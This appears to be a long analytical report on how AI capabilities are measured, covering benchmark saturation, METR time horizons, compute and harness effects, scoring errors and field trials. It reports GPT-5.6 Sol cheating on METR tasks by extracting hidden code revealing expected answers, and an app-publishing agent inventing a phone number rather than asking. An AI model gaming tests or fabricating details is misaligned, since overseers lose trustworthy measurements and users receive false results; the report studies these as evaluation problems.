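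Chan's argument is largely about cost. To add 50 tasks of 32 hours each and have two people complete every one, METR would need at least 3,200 hours of specialist work. He estimates that this would easily cost more than $1 million, excluding task design. In 2024, many academics were shocked that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, had cost $100,000.

A million dollars is not much for a large AI company, so time is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Evaluators have to design the tasks, find people who can do them, wait for the results and fix whatever is broken. Chan warns that models may outgrow a benchmark before it is finished. At the 89-day doubling time that METR estimated in January, the horizon would go from 16 to 32 hours in three months. Even if it doubled only about every seven months, as METR found for 2019 to 2025, a suite of 32-hour tasks ordered in May 2026 would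 be in the middle of the leading models' range by the end of the year.

Chan thought it likely that, if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in leading models. Among the substitutes he considered, uplift studies take months, outside forecasters may lack crucial information, and the public has reason to distrust a company's survey of its own staff. Independent auditors with access to internal information looked more promising, but such arrangements were only beginning.

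Evaluators could also test models on problems that nobody has solved. They would not need to pay people to establish the answers, and could give the same new problems to several models at once. But each problem can be used only once, because its solution may end up in the training data of later models. And a model that fails to prove a mathematical conjecture may still be able to break into a bank's computer systems.

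Saturated benchmarks may be less alarming than Chan finds them, because benchmark tasks are much tidier than most work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scores. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that extrapolations of METR's 80% horizon are 33 times as long as the tasks AI completes with 80% reliability inside OpenAI. So a model may saturate a benchmark and still be far from able to replace a researcher. This is less reassuring for hacking, because an attacker, like a benchmark's scoring program, can often tell at once whether an attempt has worked.

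Chan also saw that better tests could not solve the whole problem. An upper bound disappears when the test is too easy, but also when the model really has the dangerous ability. In the second case, a perfect benchmark would give an alarming result, and the developer would need safeguards instead of a harder test. His forecast means that developers will lose their simplest argument for release, even for models whose dangers remain uncertain, but it doesn't imply that measurement will fail everywhere.

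### Harder tests keep arriving

One reply to Chan is that evaluators have kept producing successors to outgrown benchmarks. Cybersecurity offers the best examples. In early 2024, the models that the UK AI Security Institute tested completed just over 10% of its apprentice-level tasks. By late 2025, those tested completed half, and one model had completed an expert-level task, which usually requires more than ten years' experience. The length of cyber task that models could complete in half of attempts grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The institute estimated that this length was doubling at least every eight months.

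The 32-step attack on a simulated company network was a much harder test that takes a person 20 hours. If the horizon had kept doubling every eight months from one hour in mid-2025, it would have reached 20 hours around spring 2028. Mythos Preview was already completing the attack some of the time in April 2026, about two years earlier. The comparison is rough, because the institute's estimate concerned a 50% success rate on many tasks and the network attack is one exercise with no defenders.

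But the institute's tests could still measure improvement, because Mythos Preview failed most of its attempts and never completed the industrial control simulation. Evaluators can also make a simulated network harder to attack without making the task longer, which is an advantage over METR's suite. They can add defenders, penalize an attacker who sets off alarms, or fix the easiest flaws. This takes engineering work, but it doesn't require dozens of specialists to spend weeks timing themselves.

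Companies were building new cyber tests as well. In late June, the testing company Irregular released a benchmark that asks models to run code on a remote machine, gain greater privileges and reach a restricted network. Axios reports that Wiz and Vals AI were developing similar ones. David Slater of Armadin said its agents, which had additional training and help from human experts, surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. He called such benchmarks "useless" by late 2025. Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, so he has an interest in making this claim, but other evidence supports it. In September, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also says that the model found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, which gave a better idea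 of its abilities than the perfect score did.

METR has also changed the tasks it uses. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks, including a constrained contest to train a small language model quickly and a dataset for testing reasoning about conceptual arguments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a larger update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report.

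Models had plenty of room to improve on some of the open-ended tasks. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Benchmarks that require judgment can therefore still be hard for leading models, but people have to do more of the grading, and they may disagree. These failures don't set an upper bound on dangerous abilities in general, because a model that designs poor evaluations may still be excellent at hacking.

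Whether a test that lasts only months is good enough depends partly on how long its successor takes to build. Suppose a suite takes eight months to build and the time horizon doubles every four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time close to that, 4.2 months, for METR's 80% horizon. To last four months after launch, the suite would need tasks eight times as long as the horizon when building starts. If that horizon is 16 hours, the tasks would have to be 128 hours long, or more than three working weeks each. Timing two people on each of 50 such tasks would take 12,800 hours and cost about $4 million at the hourly rate implied by Chan's estimate. Since each suite takes twice as long to build as it lasts, evaluators would always need two in preparation.

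Benchmarks that models soon outgrow can still show what those models can do. ARC-AGI-3, for example, showed a large improvement as soon as OpenAI released Astra. But to rule out an ability, evaluators need a test that the current model still fails, and they need it when the developer decides whether to release the model. METR's time horizons did not provide this for much of 2026. METR warned in May that readings above 16 hours were unreliable, and it published an update with much longer tasks in November. OpenAI released Astra between those dates. METR and others had different tests during those six months, but the update to the best-known measure of AI agents' abilities came too late to keep pace.

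### Errors inside the benchmarks

All these lifetimes depend on the benchmarks scoring models correctly, and often they don't. Some errors hide ability, because a model loses the point for a correct solution if the answer key is wrong. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of all its problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). Such errors can also make a benchmark seem to last longer than it does, because scores stop rising below 100% even after models have solved every valid problem.

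The correction accounts for little of the rise on Tier 4. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to score on, removing them would have raised the launch score only from 5% to about 9%. Astra's 98% therefore reflects real progress since 2025, although the difference between the two scores doesn't measure it exactly.

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, the version of the software benchmark that engineers had checked by hand. It chose problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A model that fixed every bug correctly, but not in the particular way the tests required, would therefore have failed about 82 problems and scored no more than about 84%.

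The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which can inflate their scores. A model that has memorized the original programmers' fix can pass even an unfair test, because the test accepts exactly that fix. Together, the two errors reward memorization over skill, so a model may outscore another that is better at coding. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

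METR has had to correct its tasks as well. For Time Horizon 1.1 it removed 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or a model could easily get credit without doing the work. Confusing instructions make a model look weaker than it is, while exploitable scoring makes it look stronger. Metavert describes cases in January where agents lost credit despite correctly following instructions to reach a stated score. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer to one task, and METR (2026) found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how evaluators treated such cheating.

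The analysis can go wrong even when the tasks are sound. In March, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The correction lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The mistake had also overstated what models could do, which is safer than understating it, as a wrong answer key can.

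## Controlled experiments: how compute, tools and scoring change the result

A higher score can come from a better model or from a more generous test. Evaluators can tell these apart by keeping the model fixed and changing only the token limit, the harness or the scoring. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the broadest experiment of this kind, which looked at compute limits. It published the details in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* and discussed what they mean for testing in *More compute, more capability*.

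The researchers gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, dating from May 2025 to March 2026, up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. Each model used the same simple harness and made ten attempts at each task. In half of the attempts, the researchers told the model whether each answer it submitted was correct. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. When an attempt became too long for the model to read at once, the harness replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary, a technique called compaction. The study also reused AISI's results from 71 short hacking tasks and from The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, which brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

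The table shows the average gain on the five main benchmarks when the researchers raised the token limit from the highest value that published tests normally use.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) | Still improving at the raised limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mainly the newer models |
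| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | Some models |
| TerminalBench (work in a computer terminal) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some models |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | No |

The software gains look small partly because published tests already allow so many tokens. AISI found that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. But a low starting limit doesn't guarantee a gain, since HealthBench had the lowest limit and performance on it hardly changed. AISI suggests that compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. The FrontierMath result is the least certain, because it rests on only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between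 models.

In hacking, extra compute made a large difference. On about 8% of AISI's short tasks, models succeeded only after using 10 million tokens, and no model completed The Last Ones, a longer exercise, with a budget below 30 million. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier AISI study with the testing company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. Those runs cost about $10 each on average at a limit of 50 million tokens, and none cost more than $60. At that average, testing ten models five times on each of 71 tasks would cost about $35,500, which a government institute can afford. Long exercises cost more per run, but token prices don't explain why so many published tests stop early.

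A low token limit reduces measured performance most on long tasks. For its own hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had needed with the time a skilled person takes. Tokens rose with human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needed about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine a strong model's time horizon.

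The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that, at the current frontier, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the 80% time horizon in hacking from roughly 2 hours to 14. The longest hacking task AISI used takes a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. For models released over the past year, the measured horizon also grew about 60% faster with the larger budget. If it doubled every four months on the small budget, it would double every two and a half months on the large one.

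The trend is steeper because newer models benefit more from extra tokens. They solve harder tasks and solve them more consistently. They also use fewer tokens per solution, but this improvement is smaller and less regular. But on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, newer models do worse than their predecessors.

### Did the gains level off?

AISI treated a model's curve as flat if, at the rate of improvement near the token limit, ten times more tokens would add less than one percentage point. By this standard, all ten models that attempted the short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped improving at a low level and Claude Mythos Preview at a high one. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* also found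 no plateau among seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026.

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reached a less favorable conclusion about extra compute. Across ten leading models, longer runs eventually stopped helping, and running several attempts at once helped less than it might have because models often failed to choose the right answer from among their attempts. But the study left out methods that shorten the record of a long run, such as the compaction that AISI used. Both results could be right if models can use more tokens only when such methods keep that record manageable.

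AISI's researchers gave full credit on most benchmarks if any of a model's submissions was correct. That scoring leaves out the difficulty of choosing an answer, but a customer who receives five different answers has to work out which one to trust. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 points when the researchers told the model whether it was right, and by 9.3 points when they didn't. Some deployed systems get equivalent feedback, because a program runs or crashes and a stolen password works or doesn't. Someone asking for advice on an unusual contract has no such check. AISI's results with feedback are therefore more realistic for hacking than for most professional advice.

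### One model, two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model saves. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations.

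Those two scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. With both harnesses at the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter, so changing the harness added about 36 points. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, at $17,332 compared with $26,098 for the Standard run. Even with reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

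OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an older model. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), it explained that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again after each move. In long games, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth as many output tokens.

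ARC-AGI-3 scores reflect how few actions a model needs compared with a human baseline, not just the share of games it solves. The Standard score measures how well a model learns a game when it has to manage its own memory through notes. It is the better score for comparing companies because every model gets the same interface. The Provider Adapter score measures how Astra performs with the memory features its developer built for it.

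The Provider Adapter is closer to a deployed system, since OpenAI says it uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but anyone assessing what its customers can do should still test the model with the features those customers have. Astra can write and run code in Codex, but neither harness allowed this. In a separate test that did, Astra built its own search programs and maze solvers.

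Comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates the improvement between models. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large gain over Sol.

### How to score a model that cheats

Evaluators can also change a result without running the model again. When METR (2026) measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task prohibited. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests its final program would have to pass. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways from the same runs.

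| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Tasks the model completed within the rules |
| Not at all, by discarding the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The runs in which METR detected no cheating |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | – | Tasks on which the model got a passing score by any means |

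The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If the horizon doubled every four months, a real increase of that size would take about a year and a half.

When a model cheats on a run, we don't know whether it could have completed the task honestly. METR's standard rule counts the run as a failure, which may understate the model's ability. Discarding these runs instead left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. It may also bias the remaining data, because a model has more reason to cheat on tasks it can't do, so the remaining runs would be mostly ones it found easy. With the cheating runs discarded, the estimate is 71 hours, but it is very imprecise, since the upper end of its interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

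For a customer who wants working software, 11.3 hours is the figure of the three that best reflects deployment, because a program that passes only by exploiting its tests is useless. A security team may care more about the exploits, since a model that can get around a test's restrictions might also get around a company's. But the figure of over 270 hours doesn't measure skill at getting around restrictions, because METR designed its tasks to test something else.

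METR did not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend, to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research. METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and task instructions can change how often a model cheats. A customer who explains the rules differently might therefore see the same model cheat more or less often.

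### Fixed budgets and repeated attempts

Mathematics offers a cleaner test, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 open conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős to prove or disprove in Lean. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four resolved none.

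Epoch AI then made more attempts with the same pre-release version of Astra, using larger budgets and different versions of the harness. Across all attempts, Astra resolved five conjectures using more than $220,000 of compute, compared with two conjectures and about $20,000 in the benchmark run. Epoch AI's 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures all failed.

Larger budgets and luck probably both contributed to the three additional solutions. Astra resolved one of the three conjectures in two of four attempts and each of the other two in one of three. But none of these solutions cost less than $363, so repeating the $300 attempt might not have found them. Because the budgets and harnesses changed together, the results can't show how much either contributed. Epoch AI stresses in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that the five solutions are not a benchmark score.

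Even the official score depended on which prices the test used. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices when Epoch AI ran the test, so the harness used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost $545–572. Astra resolved a third conjecture in this run at an actual cost of $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom later removed it from the score. The correction was fair, but Astra had planned its work around a budget display that overstated how much money it had left.

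The score of two out of 68 is the right figure for comparing models and for describing what one customer might get from a single $300 attempt. The score of five is closer to what a well-funded user could get from the deployed model by trying repeatedly. Both may understate how useful Astra would be to a mathematician, who could accept an ordinary written proof rather than one in Lean. In an earlier case, an 18-page AI proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because the standard library lacked a result the proof relied on. The agents also had no internet access, and their collection of research papers ended in 2022.

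Astra's failures are not an upper bound on what AI could do with these problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October. OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs included solutions to many of them. Those solutions involved other systems and other budgets, so they can't be used to estimate what more compute would have done for Astra.

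The number of attempts matters even when every attempt has the same budget. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves a task in 5% of attempts. It will fail five times in a row 77% of the time and ten times in a row about 60% of the time (0.95^10), so evaluators who make ten or fewer runs will more often than not conclude that the model can't do the task. They would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, and 100 runs would raise that chance to 99.4%.

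This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same 5% chance of success. Real attempts often share a weakness, such as a missing tool or a misleading instruction. Suppose the model succeeds half the time in one test setup out of ten and never in the other nine. Its average success rate is still 5%, but if evaluators choose one setup at random and run 100 attempts in it, they have only about a 10% chance of seeing any success. They would then learn more by changing the setup than by repeating the same test. Similarly, Epoch AI's 172 failures don't show that Astra had a small chance of success on each of the 56 conjectures, since some may have been entirely beyond it.

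### What academic papers leave out

Readers can allow for a small budget or a weak harness only if researchers report it. *Frontier Lag* examined 18,574 academic papers that tested language models on practical tasks, out of 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026. It compared medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. A language model extracted the details from the papers, and two people coded a sample to check its work.

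The audit could compare the best model tested with the best one available at the time for 12,668 papers, using Epoch AI's capability index. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. Of the five fields, scientific reasoning had the smallest median gap (about 3 points) and education had the largest (nearly 13).

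The size of the overall gap is uncertain because fewer than one in five of the papers available to the audit in full text gave a test date. Where the date was missing, the audit used an assumed date of 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those papers may be more careful than the rest, but the difference is a good reason not to rely on the larger figure. Vague reporting may also account for some of the oldest models in the audit. It listed GPT-3.5 or an older model as the main model in 810 of 8,775 papers from 2025, but only 174 of these papers named GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Most of the others gave only the name "ChatGPT".

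The evidence that papers omit test settings is stronger. Among papers with available full text, only 21.2% of those testing reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on, and only 5.6% of those testing models that could use tools reported whether the model had access to them. About 1.2% reported every setting that applied to their model. Yet around half of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested.

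The audit did not repeat any of the studies, so it doesn't show how many would have reached a different conclusion with a newer model or better elicitation. It found no reliable difference in the age and strength of the models tested between papers with negative conclusions and those with positive ones. This counts against the suspicion that researchers who say AI can't do something have usually tested weaker models. On whether testing keeps pace, the audit is mainly a warning about academic papers, because developers and government institutes usually test new models much sooner.

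### Better elicitation or better models?

In some cases, better elicitation could explain all of a measured rise. On AISI's hacking tasks, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the horizon about sevenfold, or by 2.8 doublings. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the smaller budget, so the increase was equivalent to about 13 months of progress. An unchanged model tested with the smaller budget one year and the larger budget the next would therefore have appeared to improve at about the usual rate. On HealthBench, extra tokens made almost no difference, so comparing results from different budgets would hardly matter.

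When the model and the test both change, there may be no single correct way to divide the gain between them. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 is 92 points above Sol's 7.8%. Changing the model first, on the Standard harness, accounts for 55 of those points and leaves 37, or about 40%, for the harness and reasoning setting. But retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score on the public games by only 25 points. If they had done the same on the private games, changing the harness first would have accounted for about 27% of the gain. The harness's share depends on which change comes first because the harness helps the better model more.

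*Frontier Lag* tried to break down a larger difference on SWE-bench Verified, from 80.8% for a strong model with good elicitation to an estimated 9.9% after nine downgrades. Only three of the steps came from direct measurements on that benchmark, and each of those also involved a change of model. To separate the effect of the model from that of the test conditions, evaluators would have to run the old and new models under both the old and new conditions, and they seldom publish all four results.

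However, elicitation can't explain all of the rise in capability. The time horizons AISI measured doubled every 4.7 months even with a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens, and Astra far outperformed Sol on the same Standard harness. A fixed test can also understate progress, because newer models make better use of the extra compute and memory that the test doesn't provide.

When better elicitation raises the score of a model that is already in use, evaluators are discovering an ability that its users may already have had. This happened in OpenAI's July experiment. Sol's low official score came from a harness without memory features that ChatGPT and Codex already used, so it understated what the deployed system could do.

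## Real tasks and field trials: capability outside the test suite

Evaluators can change the compute, the harness or the scoring, but the model still works on tasks they designed. Real work also involves vague instructions, outside services, and people who have to check or use the result. Evidence from real work can reveal abilities that tests missed, or show that a model with a high score does worse in practice than expected.

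Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmark scores can be too high or too low. Training to the test can inflate scores and even make a product worse. A medical model gets more multiple-choice questions right if it guesses when unsure, but a doctor needs to know when the model is unsure. Scores can be too low because evaluators can't spend $1,000 on each of several hundred tasks, or keep a person standing by in case a website blocks the agent. An average over many tasks also reveals little about the best an agent can do with enough money and help.

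Kapoor and colleagues classify evaluations along five dimensions, none of which is decisive by itself. They also started CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a group of 17 researchers who plan to run open-world evaluations regularly. The table compares a typical benchmark with the group's first experiment.

| Dimension | Typical benchmark | First CRUX experiment |
|---|---|---|
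| Openness | A closed test environment | Apple's real App Store |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours | Many linked steps over ten days |
| Number of tasks | Dozens or hundreds | One |
| Human intervention | None after set-up | Allowed for obstacles unrelated to the skill |
| Method of evaluation | An automatic score | Close reading of the agent's record |

### An agent publishes an iPhone app

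The researchers mainly wanted to know whether an agent could get through Apple's submission process, so they asked for a simple app. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a virtual Mac, an email account and the necessary developer accounts, and ran it in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. In about 45 minutes, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

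People stepped in five times. Four times, the cause was a harness crash or one of Apple's rules, such as not letting software approve its two-factor login requests. The fifth intervention was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of login details it already had. After a researcher prompted it, the agent found a stored key and carried on. A benchmark's designers would have had to remove the obstacles behind the other four interventions in advance or wrongly count them against the agent.

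The experiment cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on building and submitting the app. The rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through, without being told to, the agent handed these checks to subagents and shortened its notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. A spammer who didn't monitor the queue could submit 40 such apps for $1,000.

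Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about this result four weeks before publishing it. They describe it as an early warning, but also note that Apple's reviews already appeared to be slowing, possibly because developers were using coding agents. If so, the ability was having some effect on Apple before the evaluators had documented it.

When Apple's form required a phone number, the agent invented one instead of asking, which a pass-or-fail score would have hidden. The researchers had told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged this. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing, and its store screenshot had obvious formatting errors. Apple's approval therefore shows that an agent can get an app published, but not that it can make a good one.

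### What one run can establish

The agent succeeded in its only attempt, so the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the run did not show how the agent would handle a rejection. Even with more runs, it would be difficult to compare the agent fairly with next year's models, because Apple's process and the advice available online will have changed.

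It is also hard to separate the agent's work from people's help. The researchers spent about eight hours setting up the accounts and software for a task that took the agent 45 minutes, and they fixed several problems during two practice runs. They acknowledge that counting the harness crash as an infrastructure fault rather than the agent's failure was a judgment call. They published the full record so others could check such decisions.

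The app experiment revealed an ability that coding benchmarks had not tested, rather than contradicting a low score. Other open-world evaluations have found both strengths and weaknesses. Kapoor and colleagues describe how Claude agents wrote a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) for about $20,000. It could compile the core of the Linux operating system, but the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those from a standard compiler with its optimizations switched off. Once the project reached about 100,000 lines, fixing one bug tended to break something else, a problem that few short coding tasks would have exposed.

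Results on text tasks can also be a poor guide to work on a screen. An evaluation at Epoch AI in February 2026 found that agents' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to use a computer visually. If that ratio applied to Claude Opus 4.6, its horizon of about 12 hours would fall to between 7 and 18 minutes for such work, even by the lenient standard of succeeding half the time.

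Most of these accounts come from the people who ran the experiments, with little independent checking. Experimenters also have more reason to publish when their agent produces a working compiler than when it produces nothing. The published successes are therefore good evidence of what agents can do, but not of how often they succeed.

### Research questions without a fixed answer

The CRUX team planned a new experiment every one to two months, according to Princeton. A later experiment tested whether agents could do AI research, a subject on which automatically scored tests may be especially misleading. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not find the answers online. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The researchers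 call this method a shadow evaluation.

Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful graphics processors for each of two questions. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data in a table differ from the data a model can handle. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave one of the resulting papers a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

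The agents did all the engineering themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and produced complete papers. Even collaborators who work on AI research and evaluation had underestimated the agents' engineering ability. Beforehand, nine of the eleven who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The agents failed because of poor research judgment. The one studying personas planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but settled on one after five hours. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours on the basis of weak experiments, then argued that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist. Other AI systems reviewed the work and pointed out many of the same faults as the human experts did. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and both stopped with more than half of their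 model budget unspent.

Many benchmarks can't detect this weakness because their designers decide in advance what counts as success. METR's failure to get models to produce useful AI evaluations suggests the same weakness. High scores on well-defined research tasks therefore overstate how close these agents were to running a whole project.

The study is small, and its graders were not neutral, since they knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. The paper discloses that some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. But the scores were so low, and the AI reviewers' criticisms so similar, that bias probably doesn't explain the rejections. Ordinary blind review would not have been reliable either. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on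 about a quarter of the decisions.

Poor elicitation is a more serious possibility, since the instructions required a paper and gave the agents no option to report failure. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. The model used a better dataset but made many of the same mistakes, and it spent its $3,000 in just over two days. They could not test Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research. Their results are evidence about two strong models in mid-2026, not an upper bound on how well AI can do research. OpenAI released the more capable Astra in September.

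### Novices in a biology laboratory

Tests of biological knowledge may overstate how much a model helps someone in a laboratory. In the UK AI Security Institute's uplift study, AI helped people write protocols for recovering a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI also helped people carry out such work.

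Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models. The other 76 had only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, where they had to choose their own methods and materials. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

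The main outcome was whether a participant grew human cells, assembled DNA and produced a virus. Four people with AI did all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). In cell culture alone, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet-only group succeeded, a difference that was just short of statistical significance.

With so few people finishing, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates on the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a large drop in success to a rise from 6.6% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they observed in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

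Measured by partial progress, the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so a modest benefit is more likely than none. They added this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

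The models did well on benchmarks but did not give these users a large advantage. In the DNA task, models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Novices are also less able than experts to spot a mistake or ask a good follow-up question. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because a video can show how to handle cells. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, so more skilled users might have benefited more from the same models.

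The trial's results were also out of date when they were published in February 2026, because the trial ran from June to August 2025. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so most of their work relied on older models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that leading AI could do.

Some delay is unavoidable, because researchers have to recruit people, let them work for weeks and then analyze the results. Eight months passed between the start of this trial and its publication. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it quadruples in that time. Nobody knows how much that improvement, measured mainly on software, helps a novice in a laboratory. The delay matters more when a trial finds that a model didn't help novices, because that result is weak evidence about the model's successors. If an old model clearly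 did help, a newer one probably would too.

### More code and the same number of reviewers

Software companies provide evidence over longer periods. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before merging.

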